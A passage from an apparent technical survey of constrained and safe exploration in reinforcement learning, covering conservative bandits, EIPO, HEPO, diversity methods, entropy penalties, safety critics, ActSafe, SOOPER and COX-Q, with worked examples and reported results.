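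If the agent can show that a pair's average utility is at most $c$ below the best item's, the better item in the pair scores at least $0.5 - c/4$. Suppose the trusted item scores 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.05$, so that each round requires 0.38. A pair with $c = 0.4$ is certain to score at least 0.4 and needs no budget. A pair with $c = 1$ might score only 0.25, which is 0.13 below the requirement. Each fallback to the trusted item adds 0.02 to the budget, so seven fallbacks are enough to cover the shortfall.

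Since only the better item in a pair counts, the agent can fall back on the trusted item and show it with whichever promising item would be most informative. This keeps improving the agent's estimates, whereas pairing the trusted item with itself would be just as safe but would make the user's choice random and uninformative. As a result, the extra loss from being conservative does not grow with the number of rounds.

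In simulations with 50 items per round, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10,000 rounds, an unconstrained learner's average total score fell to 84% of the trusted items' total and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, and its total loss against the best items was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. Always showing the trusted item lost 3.5 times as much as the conservative version. These results do not test the guarantee, because Deb and colleagues had shrunk the theoretical error limits to a twentieth of their original size. The condition also lets the agent show one poor item in every pair, and good pairs can offset bad ones. Deb and colleagues leave open how to make every pair meet the limit and how to extend the method to policies whose actions affect later states.

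## Maximising exploration subject to a return constraint

An agent can also look for the policy that explores most widely among those whose expected return meets a required minimum. Depending on the method, exploring widely means collecting intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states, finding several different ways to do a task, or visiting all states as evenly as possible.

Intrinsic reward matters most when extrinsic reward is rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that acts at random almost never scores, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Random network distillation (RND), a popular remedy, trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The agent receives the prediction error as an intrinsic reward, which tends to be larger in states unlike those it has already seen.

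### Two routes and a bonus weight

The usual objective is $J(\pi) + w J_I(\pi)$, where $J_I$ is the expected intrinsic return and $w$ is a fixed bonus weight. Suppose an agent can take two routes. The route to the goal has a return of 10 and an intrinsic return of 1, while a corridor full of unfamiliar objects has a return of 2 and an intrinsic return of 6. The objective is $10 + w$ for the goal route and $2 + 6w$ for the corridor. The agent therefore always heads for the goal if $w$ is below 1.6 and always takes the corridor if $w$ is above 1.6.

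With a return floor of 8 and intrinsic return as the objective, the agent takes the corridor in 25% of episodes. Its expected return is exactly 8 and its intrinsic return is 2.25. No fixed weight reliably produces this policy. At $w = 1.6$, every mixture of the two routes scores 11.6, so training need not settle on 25%. The multiplier therefore has to keep adjusting as the policy changes. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one could find the right multiplier, fix it and solve the resulting unconstrained problem.

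The critical weight also changes during training. As the corridor becomes familiar, its intrinsic return might fall from 6 to 3, which would raise the critical weight from 1.6 to 4. The return floor would still allow the agent to take the corridor in 25% of episodes.

### EIPO: two policies and a multiplier

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, introduced Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It keeps the sum of both rewards as the objective but adds a constraint on the extrinsic part:

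$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + J_I(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi').$$

This sets the floor at the highest achievable return. If the agent could enforce this floor exactly, intrinsic reward would only affect the choice between equally good policies, and the agent in the example would always head for the goal. Any benefit has to come during training, while the agent does not yet know the highest achievable return.

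EIPO estimates that return with a second policy, $\pi_E$, which learns from extrinsic reward alone. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives the min-max problem

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \min_{\pi_E}\ \big[(1+\lambda)J(\pi) + J_I(\pi) - \lambda J(\pi_E)\big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the mixed policy $\pi$ trains on the reward $(1+\lambda)r + r_I$, where $r_I$ is the intrinsic reward. The multiplier then changes according to the difference between the two policies' returns:

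$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda - \eta_\lambda\,(J(\pi) - J(\pi_E))\},$$

with step size $\eta_\lambda$. If the mixed policy earns 6 and the task policy earns 10, $\lambda$ rises and extrinsic reward counts for more. If exploration has led the mixed policy to a better return, $\lambda$ falls. Intrinsic reward never disappears completely. To reduce its weight to a tenth of the extrinsic reward's, $\lambda$ has to reach 9, and it starts at 0.5.

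Training two policies would normally require twice as many episodes, so EIPO shares them:

1. The task policy collects episodes and keeps training on extrinsic reward. The mixed policy learns from the same episodes.
2. When the objective stops improving, the agent updates $\lambda$ and the policies swap roles. The mixed policy now collects the episodes, and the task policy learns from what it finds.
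3. When progress stops again, they swap back.

Learning from another policy's episodes relies on the clipped surrogate objective from PPO, which is accurate only if the two policies are similar. The derivation starts from a lower bound that includes a penalty for the largest KL divergence in any state. EIPO replaces this penalty with clipping, which is practical but no longer guarantees the bound. The derivation also assumes that the two policies are identical at the start of step 1, but the algorithm does not enforce this.

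### EIPO on Atari games

Chen and colleagues first built a small maze similar to the two-route example. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal near the top, while objects in a corridor at the bottom moved to new places each episode and so stayed novel. Over five runs, RND with a fixed weight did worse than training on extrinsic reward alone, and EIPO did better than both. EIPO's multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and later rose.

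The main test used 61 Atari games with at least five runs per method. To compare two methods, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that a random run of one would outscore a random run of the other on the same game. Against extrinsic reward alone, this probability was 0.49 for plain RND (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) and 0.65 for EIPO (0.62 to 0.67). Keeping the two policies similar without the return constraint gave no such gain, so the constraint seems to matter. EIPO also outscored a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59.

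The table shows average scores for five of the games.

| Game | Extrinsic reward only | RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 4,929 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 137,036 |

EIPO's average score was 9% lower than that of extrinsic-only training on Crazy Climber and 11% lower on Gopher, although a caption in the paper describes EIPO as matching or beating extrinsic-only training in every game. The Gopher result may have little to do with the constraint, because EIPO builds on a version of RND that rescales the game's rewards, and that version alone scored only 2,860 on Gopher.

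On the 30 games where RND helped, the mean score relative to extrinsic-only training was 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND. Both means come almost entirely from Montezuma's Revenge, where extrinsic-only training scored almost nothing. The medians were 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND. EIPO therefore roughly kept the benefit of the bonus on games that need exploration, and its clearest advantage was on games where the bonus does harm.

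The results were weaker with another intrinsic reward, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards the agent for reaching states it failed to predict. Chen and colleagues tested it on six games with the same multiplier settings. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so ICM rewards dying. EIPO narrowed the gap to extrinsic-only training in this game. In the driving game Enduro, EIPO did well with RND but poorly with ICM because it could not switch the bonus off. EIPO is meant to avoid tuning for each kind of bonus, but its initial multiplier and step size may still need it.

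### What the return is compared with

EIPO's constraint compares the mixed policy with a task policy that is still learning. Early in training, a mixed policy with a return of 5 satisfies the constraint if the task policy has a return of 4, even if a trusted policy would have a return of 90. Replacing $J(\pi_E)$ with a fixed $J_{\min}$ would set an absolute minimum return, but the multiplier would still respond only after the return had dropped below that minimum.

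The reference can also be too weak to be useful. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, using hand-designed helper rewards in place of a novelty bonus. EIPO did better than training on task reward alone, but no better than training on the helper rewards alone. On such tasks, a policy trained only on task reward often learns very little, so it is easy to match. The paper's own method, HEPO, requires the agent to do at least as well as a policy trained on the helper rewards. HEPO beat that policy with a probability of 62%.

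Twelve graduate students then wrote helper rewards for teaching a robot arm to open a cabinet. HEPO scored significantly higher than ordinary PPO with nine of the twelve. Two of the students had accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO has no convergence guarantee, and because it trains its reference policy at the same time, the minimum return it must reach changes during training.

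*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents EFXplorer, a form of monotonic improvement with exploration as the objective. The method maximises the intrinsic return of several cooperating agents while requiring that the team's return does not fall below that of a reference policy, such as the previous one.

In EFXplorer, each agent has an exploration budget, the intrinsic return it is expected to reach. For every action, the algorithm compares the action's extrinsic advantage with the expected surplus over the budget and trains the agent on the smaller of the two, without weighting either reward. If the advantage is −2 and the surplus is 3, the action counts as a mistake, however novel the result. If the advantage is 2 and the surplus is −1, the agent learns from the intrinsic reward.

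The guarantee follows from the performance difference lemma. If the new policy takes only actions with non-negative advantage under the reference policy, its return cannot be lower than the reference policy's. Checking every action in every state is impossible in a large task, so EFXplorer applies the condition to sampled actions with estimated advantages. Return can therefore fall, and small losses can add up from one reference policy to the next. The algorithm also raises a budget after a single episode whose return exceeds a running reference, though that return may have been high by chance.

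In one test, eight agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor. A fixed bonus weight of 0.1 worked well, but weights of 0.02 and 1 did not. A version with a Lagrange multiplier needed a high starting value to keep the team coordinated. EFXplorer was competitive on all the tasks in this comparison without such a weight, though the best speed for changing its budgets varied by task.

### Several policies, all nearly optimal

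Another use of the reversed problem is to find a varied set of good policies. A robot that knows several ways to walk may cope better when a leg fails or the ground changes. Zahavy and colleagues train the policies one after another:

1. The agent learns a policy that maximises extrinsic reward. Its average reward per step, $v^*$, sets the standard.
2. It computes a diversity reward that favours behaviour unlike that of the policies found so far.
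3. It trains a new policy to maximise this diversity reward while earning an average of at least $\alpha v^*$, then returns to step 2.

They set $\alpha = 0.9$. As with other limits that use a fraction, this makes sense only if $v^*$ is positive.

To measure diversity, they describe each policy by its successor features, $\psi$, which are the long-run averages of observed quantities such as joint positions and velocities. With $\phi(s)$ for the features of a single state, one of their diversity rewards is

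$$r_d(s) = \min_k\ \big[-\phi(s)\cdot\psi^k\big],$$

where $k$ runs over the earlier policies. Suppose there are two features, for lifting the left leg and lifting the right. If the first policy has $\psi = (0.9, 0.1)$, lifting the left leg earns −0.9 and lifting the right earns −0.1, so the next policy prefers the right. Once the set also contains $(0.1, 0.9)$, lifting either leg earns −0.9 and standing on both earns 0.

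The agent trains on the reward $\sigma(\lambda)\,r + (1-\sigma(\lambda))\,r_d$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. When average reward is too low, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises, which puts more weight on the task reward $r$. The paper describes a lower $\lambda$ as putting more emphasis on extrinsic reward, which contradicts its formula.

For a simulated two-legged walker, the method found eight ways to stand, including on either leg, with legs spread and while stamping. All but one of the walker's policies met the 90% limit. A simulated dog learned to stand on three legs in various ways, whereas without the diversity reward it always stood on four. Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity only by eye. Their estimate of average reward includes about 50 steps out of 1,000 from before the policy settles into its normal behaviour. They put the effect at about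 5%, half of the permitted loss.

The constraint applies to finished policies. Zahavy and colleagues note that a new policy may violate it for many updates early in training, and they regularise $\lambda$ to keep it from getting stuck at an extreme value.

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) develops this approach. As *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains, one policy in the set maximises extrinsic reward alone, and each of the others has its own multiplier that shifts it between the task and diversity. In a standing task, the extrinsic reward depended on the fraction $\alpha$ but hardly on the number of policies, as expected if the constraint works. Lowering $\alpha$ allowed more diversity.

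*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) set minimum levels for several rewards at once, using a four-legged robot that had to reach a target behind a box. Each skill had to earn at least 90% of an expert policy's reward for reaching the target, 80% of its reward for smooth and safe movement, and 70% of its reward for style. The weight on diversity was one minus the largest of the three constraint weights, so one unmet minimum was enough to suppress it. On the real robot, some skills made it jump onto the box, while others took it round to the left or right.

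Looser floors generally gave more diversity, but the floors interacted. Setting floors on the task and smooth-movement rewards pushed the style reward above its own floor, and the smooth-movement reward was hard to hold at a moderate level. Cheng and colleagues also trained on the extrinsic rewards alone for the first 800 of 2,000 updates, so that the search for diversity started near the expert's level. This should reduce early violations, but the training still took place in simulation.

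### Strategies above a fixed target

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, replace the fraction of optimal return with a target that the designer chooses. A single network learns all the strategies in one run, and a code $z$, drawn at the start of each episode, tells it which one to use. Another network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(z|s)$ that strategy $z$ produced it. The intrinsic reward compares each strategy with its closest rival:

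$$r_I = \min_{z'\neq z}\ \log\frac{q(z|s)}{q(z|s)+q(z'|s)}.$$

If the discriminator cannot distinguish between two strategies, the reward is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If it assigns the correct strategy a probability of 0.9, the reward rises to $\log 0.9 \approx -0.11$.

DGPO switches the rewards on and off instead of adjusting a multiplier:

| | Return below target | Return at or above target |
|---|---|---|
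| **Strategies too similar** | Diversity only | Diversity only, at double weight |
| **Strategies different enough** | Extrinsic reward only | Both |

If the strategies become too similar, the agent stops learning from extrinsic reward even when its return is already too low (upper left cell), so the target is not a return floor. DGPO combines two constrained problems, one with a limit on diversity and one with a limit on return. The paper acknowledges that the agent cannot, in theory, solve both at once. It defends the combination as an approximation because the two stages of training did not overlap in its experiments.

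DGPO found all four solutions to a simple navigation task with four equally good landmarks, and both solutions to a harder task in which three agents had to cover three landmarks. RSPO, the only other method to find them all, learns its strategies one at a time. DGPO was more than 1.7 times as fast as RSPO on the easier task and 15 times as fast on the harder one. An approach that added a diversity bonus to the extrinsic reward found only two of the four solutions on the easier task, and often only one of the two on the harder task. In the Atari game Pong, DGPO learned one strategy that waits at the top of the screen and another that waits at the bottom. These results show that DGPO finds different strategies with good final returns, but do not measure how low return falls during training.

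### Visiting states as evenly as possible

Novelty bonuses change as the agent learns, which makes it hard to say what policy they finally favour. A more stable goal is to spread the agent's visits evenly over all states and actions. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, let $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ be its occupancy measure, scaled to sum to one. The agent maximises the entropy

$$H(\rho_\theta) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho_\theta(s,a)\log\rho_\theta(s,a).$$

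With four state-action pairs, equal visits give an entropy of 1.39, while spending 70% of the time on one pair and 10% on each of the others gives 0.94. An entropy bonus on actions does not have the same effect as one on state-action visits. An agent on a long line that moves left or right at random has the highest possible action entropy but spends most of its time near where it started.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise this entropy under constraints with their Policy Gradient Penalty method. One of the constraints they consider is a limit on expected cost. Setting the cost to minus the reward turns it into a return floor:

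$$F(\theta) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(J_{\min} - J(\theta)\big) \le 0.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because the occupancy measure sums to one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is 10 below its floor has a violation of 0.1. The method then maximises

$$H(\rho_\theta) - \beta\,[F(\theta)]_+^2,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight.

This penalty has no effect until return drops below the floor. Consider again the one-step task with expected return $100 - 4\sigma^2$, a floor of 90 and the policy's entropy as the objective. If the penalty applies to the shortfall itself, the best policy has an expected return of 89.76 at $\beta = 0.1$, 89.975 at $\beta = 1$ and 89.9975 at $\beta = 10$. With a quadratic penalty the policy settles just below the floor, whereas with a logarithmic barrier it settles just above. Raising $\beta$ reduces the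 shortfall but requires smaller steps. For gradient ascent on $\log\sigma$, the step size must stay below about 0.0025 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.00025 at $\beta = 10$, or the noise will oscillate across the limit.

### Pseudo-rewards

Entropy is not a sum of fixed rewards, since the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there. The policy gradient formula therefore doesn't apply directly. Wolf and colleagues use the chain rule: the gradient of any smooth function of $\rho_\theta$ equals an ordinary policy gradient in which the reward for each state and action is the derivative of that function with respect to $\rho_\theta(s,a)$. For a return floor, this pseudo-reward is, apart from a constant,

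$$\tilde r(s,a) = -\log\rho_\theta(s,a) + 2\beta\,[F(\theta)]_+\, r(s,a).$$

The first term is 0.69 for a pair that takes up half of the agent's time and 4.6 for one that takes up 1%. The second term is zero while return is above the floor. Below the floor, the weight on extrinsic reward grows in proportion to the shortfall, so $2\beta[F]_+$ acts like a Lagrange multiplier that depends only on the current policy.

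For each update, the agent collects a batch of episodes and estimates $\rho_\theta$ and $F$ from it. It then computes the pseudo-rewards and uses them with the same episodes to estimate the gradient. Reusing the batch biases this estimate, and the proof includes a bound on the bias.

### What the proof covers

The guarantee applies to the last policy rather than an average over training. To bring both the expected loss of entropy and the expected violation down to about $\epsilon$, the agent sets $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ and makes roughly $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates with $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes each. This takes roughly $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total, the same rate as LB-SGD. LB-SGD also keeps every policy feasible with high probability, but it has to start from a feasible policy, while the penalty method only needs one to exist.

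At $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping the expected shortfall below the return floor to 1 unit means $\epsilon = 0.01$, which requires $10^{12}$ episodes before counting constants. The constants grow roughly with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so 100 pairs multiply the requirement by about a million. The bound applies to the average over runs, so one run in ten could still end with a shortfall of 10.

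The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions and policies whose parameters correspond closely to their occupancy measures. Wolf and colleagues verify this for a softmax policy with a separate score for each action in each state, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state, which excludes a machine that always starts in the same position. A return floor makes one assumption easier to satisfy. Because return is linear in the occupancy measure, a single feasible policy guarantees that a suitable Lagrange multiplier exists.

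### Late in training and before

The experiments used limits on cost and on distance from a reference policy, not minimum returns. Wolf and colleagues compared their method with a tuned primal-dual method on a grid world (ten runs) and on a cart that must swing up a pole without leaving a fixed stretch of track (five runs). The table gives the share of policies near the end of training whose constraint violation was within a tolerance.

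| Task and tolerance | Penalty method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world, 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart and pole, 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart and pole, 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |

The penalty method was much steadier and kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86% of these policies, compared with 42%. The theory does not cover the cart's continuous states and actions. On the grid, the final entropy hardly depended on $\beta$ once $\beta$ was large enough to enforce the limit, but training took longer as $\beta$ grew, from 2,200 rounds at 0.005 to 10,000 at 100.

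Even so, about 3% of the late policies exceeded the looser tolerance, and the figures cover only the last 1,000 rounds on the grid and the last 500 with the cart. An agent that has to stay above a return floor throughout could keep the entropy part of the pseudo-reward and replace the penalty with LB-SGD's barrier and step-size limits. This combination would need its own proof, partly because $-\log\rho_\theta$ grows without limit for states the agent almost never visits. Wolf and colleagues use a smoothed entropy for this reason in their analysis.

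## Safe exploration when expected return does not capture the danger

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of breaking the machine in each episode, earning −500 when it does and 100 otherwise. Its expected return is 94, so it satisfies a constraint that expected return be at least 90. A policy that always earns 89 violates the constraint, although it never breaks anything. The risky policy is also hard to detect, because a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no breakage.

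A limit on tail risk constrains only the worst episodes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. Among the worst 5% of the risky policy's episodes, one in five has a breakage, so its CVaR is $0.2 \times (-500) + 0.8 \times 100 = -20$. A CVaR floor of 80 would rule out this policy and allow the one that always earns 89. A simpler option is to assign a separate cost of 1 to each episode with a breakage and 0 to the rest. The expected cost is then the probability of a breakage, and a limit of 0.1% rules out the risky policy.

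State-wise limits apply at every step. A car limited to 50 km/h cannot make up for driving at 80 by driving at 20 later. A Gaussian policy gives every action some probability, so it cannot meet such a limit with certainty unless something outside the policy blocks the actions that would violate it.

Even state-wise limits can miss a danger. A rover may drive down into a crater without exceeding any limit and then be unable to climb out.

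### A way back

Most theoretical guarantees for exploration assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A crashed helicopter cannot. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore accept an exploration policy only if the agent could break off at a random time $T$ and still get home. There must be a single return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent reaches home from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big) \ge p_{\text{safe}}.$$

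The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

They considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each. One labels states or actions as safe or unsafe, but the risk depends on how often the agent visits the state or takes the action. If crossing a ledge traps the agent 1% of the time, the agent has a 99% chance of getting home after one crossing and a 37% chance after a hundred. Another definition requires only that some way back exists, which doesn't help an agent that has two possible routes home and doesn't know which one is open.

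The last is to plan with the average of all the environments the agent considers possible. Suppose a door on the way home is either permanently unlocked, with probability 0.8, or permanently locked. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps pushing eventually gets through. In reality, the agent has a 20% chance of never getting through.

Deciding whether any policy meets the proper requirement is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at each step. For an all-or-nothing move that works with probability $p$, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.32 for the door. The computed chance $v$ of getting through then satisfies

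$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v,$$

which gives 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method doubles the risk of failure, but it never understates it. The agent first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that meets the requirement.

They tested this on a simulated rover, using a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°. Over 15,000 steps, an explorer with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the entropy of its height map by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with $p_{\text{safe}} = 0.98$, 12,660 with 0.90, and 35,975 with 0.70. Some caution helped exploration here, but more than necessary slowed it down. Requiring 0.98 under the plain average model did as badly as having no requirement.

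The method needs a home state, a finite set of states and a reasonable prior belief about the terrain. It also has to replan after each move, which took about 6 seconds at 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds for the unsafe explorer.

### Predicting failure before acting

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) requires much less in advance, since the agent only needs a signal when it has failed. A failure ends the episode, so the expected number of failures per episode equals the probability of failure, which the designer caps at $\chi$.

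A safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$ predicts the probability of failure after each action. The critic trains on stored experience, with an extra term that raises its predictions for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more dangerous than the data alone would suggest. At each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and takes it only if

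$$Q_C(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat f),$$

where $\hat f$ is the recent failure rate. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and a failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. Once the failure rate exceeds $\chi$, the threshold is negative, and the agent simply takes the least risky action it can find.

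The policy update is a trust-region step with a Lagrange multiplier on predicted failures. The bound on the new policy's failure probability is CPO's worst-case bound plus a term for sampling error, minus a term for the critic's overestimation. CPO's bound is loose, so this one guarantees very little unless the critic overestimates by a lot.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk. With $\chi = 0.03$ and four runs per task, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. Even with $\chi = 0$, it failed quite a few times early on because the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept these early failures as unavoidable because an agent that learns about danger only from failing has to fail a few times.

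### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Rejecting and resampling is one kind of action filter. Another replaces the proposed action $a$ with the nearest one that a model predicts to be safe:

$$\min_{a'}\ \|a' - a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(s,a') \le c_{\max},$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of the step. If a robot is 2 m from a wall, has to stay 0.5 m away and proposes to move 3 m forward, the filter lets it move 1.5 m. This enforces a state-wise limit as far as the model is accurate. The model must also look far enough ahead, since a fast car may already be unable to brake when the next step first looks dangerous.

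A filter works with any learning algorithm, including an unsafe one. A policy gradient method can treat the filter as part of the environment, and its gradient estimates remain correct. But every proposal above 1.5 m leads to the same move and the same reward, so a policy that mostly makes such proposals gets almost no gradient. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds that filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If a filter blocks everything the model is unsure about, the agent never gathers the data that would show some of it to be safe.

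### Exploring where the model is uncertain

ActSafe, their own algorithm, deliberately gathers that data. From past episodes, the agent learns a model of how the environment responds, along with the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes. Let $\mathcal{Q}_n$ be the set of models that fit the data. The agent runs the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f') \le d.$$

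The agent looks for the states and actions it knows least about, but its policy must stay within the cost limit $d$ even under the worst plausible model. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent predicts that a policy will cost 6, give or take 5. The worst case is 11, so the agent may not run it. It can run safer policies that pass through some of the same states. Once data from those policies has narrowed the error to 3, the worst case is 9 and the agent may run the original policy. After a fixed number of exploration episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward under the same constraint.

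The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It assumes at least one known safe policy, smooth dynamics of bounded complexity and well-calibrated uncertainty. It also guarantees that the agent will find a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by expanding its safe set in this way, but the number of episodes required grows at least with the sixth power of episode length.

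On two small control tasks, a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes and incurred no cost. The same algorithm without the worst-case constraint did incur costs, though it ended with a higher reward. For harder tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and gave every method 200,000 steps of data collection during which safety didn't count. After that, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than CPO and two model-based methods, and got slightly less reward than the best of them. The warm-up was under 5% of the data, but a robot that must be safe from its first step couldn't use one.

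### A trusted policy that takes over mid-episode

Another drawback of ActSafe for an agent with a return floor is that it ignores reward while expanding its safe set, so its return during that phase can be arbitrarily poor. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) presents a successor, SOOPER, that pursues reward and information together.

SOOPER relies on a trusted policy that is safe but not very good, for example one trained in a simulator. The agent keeps track of the discounted cost so far in the episode, $c_{<t}$. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if it took the action and then handed over to the trusted policy. It goes ahead only if

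$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the episode. To make $Q_c$ pessimistic, the agent adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every predicted step. If the cost limit is 10 and the episode has already accumulated 4, the action is allowed when the discounted estimate of the remaining cost is 5, but not when it is 7. Unlike the budgets of conservative exploration, this one resets each episode, so safe behavior in earlier episodes can't offset a disaster in the current one.

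The new policy trains inside the learned model, where it can do no harm. An episode ends early if the trusted policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the return that the trusted policy would still have earned. If that estimate is 40, the new policy learns to avoid the handover only where it can safely earn more than 40. An intrinsic reward for model uncertainty keeps it exploring. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent never learned to avoid the handover, and costs stayed high.

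They prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The total shortfall in return over $N$ episodes grows as $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The trusted policy must meet the limit under every model that the agent considers plausible at the start.

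Wendl and colleagues reported the highest cumulative cost at any point in training. They ran SOOPER five times on each of five simulated tasks, where the real dynamics differed from those the trusted policy had trained on, and its maximum was within the limit every time. These values are apparently averages over batches of 128 episodes. A policy with a cost of 500 in 1% of its episodes and zero in the rest would average 5, so a low maximum doesn't rule out rare disasters. The theorem doesn't rule them out either, because it limits expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

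They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the trusted policy's reward and met the constraint throughout.

### Shortening the exploratory step

Learning a model of the environment isn't always practical. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, March 2026) introduced COX-Q, which learns from stored data as SAC does but explores more deliberately. It builds on optimistic exploration, which shifts the policy's mean action in the direction where an optimistic estimate of return is highest. On its own, this shift can lead the agent into danger.

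COX-Q changes both the direction and the length of the shift. While predicted cost is below the limit, the agent follows the optimistic return gradient. Above the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the return. For example, if the return gradient is $(1,1)$, the cost gradient is $(1,0)$ and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.5, the usual combination is $(1,1) - 0.5\,(1,0) = (0.5, 1)$, which would still raise the cost. COX-Q uses $(0,1)$ instead.

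If $k$ is the rate at which predicted cost rises along the shift, the length is at most

$$\min\left\{\eta,\ \frac{d - \hat Q_c}{k}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is the normal length and $\hat Q_c$ the predicted cost. With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a rate of 4, the shift can be at most 0.5. A further rule reduces $\eta$ when recent costs have been too high.

COX-Q's critics predict quantiles of the distribution of future costs, so the constraint can apply to the tail of that distribution. In the navigation experiments, COX-Q updated its policy and multiplier using an estimate of the cost's CVaR instead of its average.

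Li and colleagues measured the average cost per episode during data collection separately from the policy's cost in tests. On four simulated running robots, with a limit of 5 and ten runs per method, COX-Q's training cost stayed close to or below the limit, especially after the early phase. On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, its training cost exceeded the limit early on and then came down. Collisions are rare in these tasks, so the critics at first underestimated their cost, and the careful exploration rule made little difference.

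The driving experiments used one training run per method and a limit of 0.01, which no method could meet while learning. Each table cell gives the number of collisions and road departures in training, then the number of collisions in 2,000 test episodes. CAL is an earlier method that estimates cost cautiously, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting its training cost.

| Task | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
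|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544; 186 | 3,215; 97 | 1,665; 99 |
| Intersection | 739; 23 | 3,589; 18 | 1,123; 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675; 36 | 3,837; 28 | 1,794; 21 |

COX-Q had about half as many training accidents as ORAC, or fewer. CAL had the fewest on all three tasks, but it had more collisions in the tests. ORAC's low collision figure for overtaking is less impressive than it looks, since the car ran out of time in 887 of the tests. Which method is safer depends on whether the training accidents happen in the real world or in simulation.

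### Giving rare failures more weight

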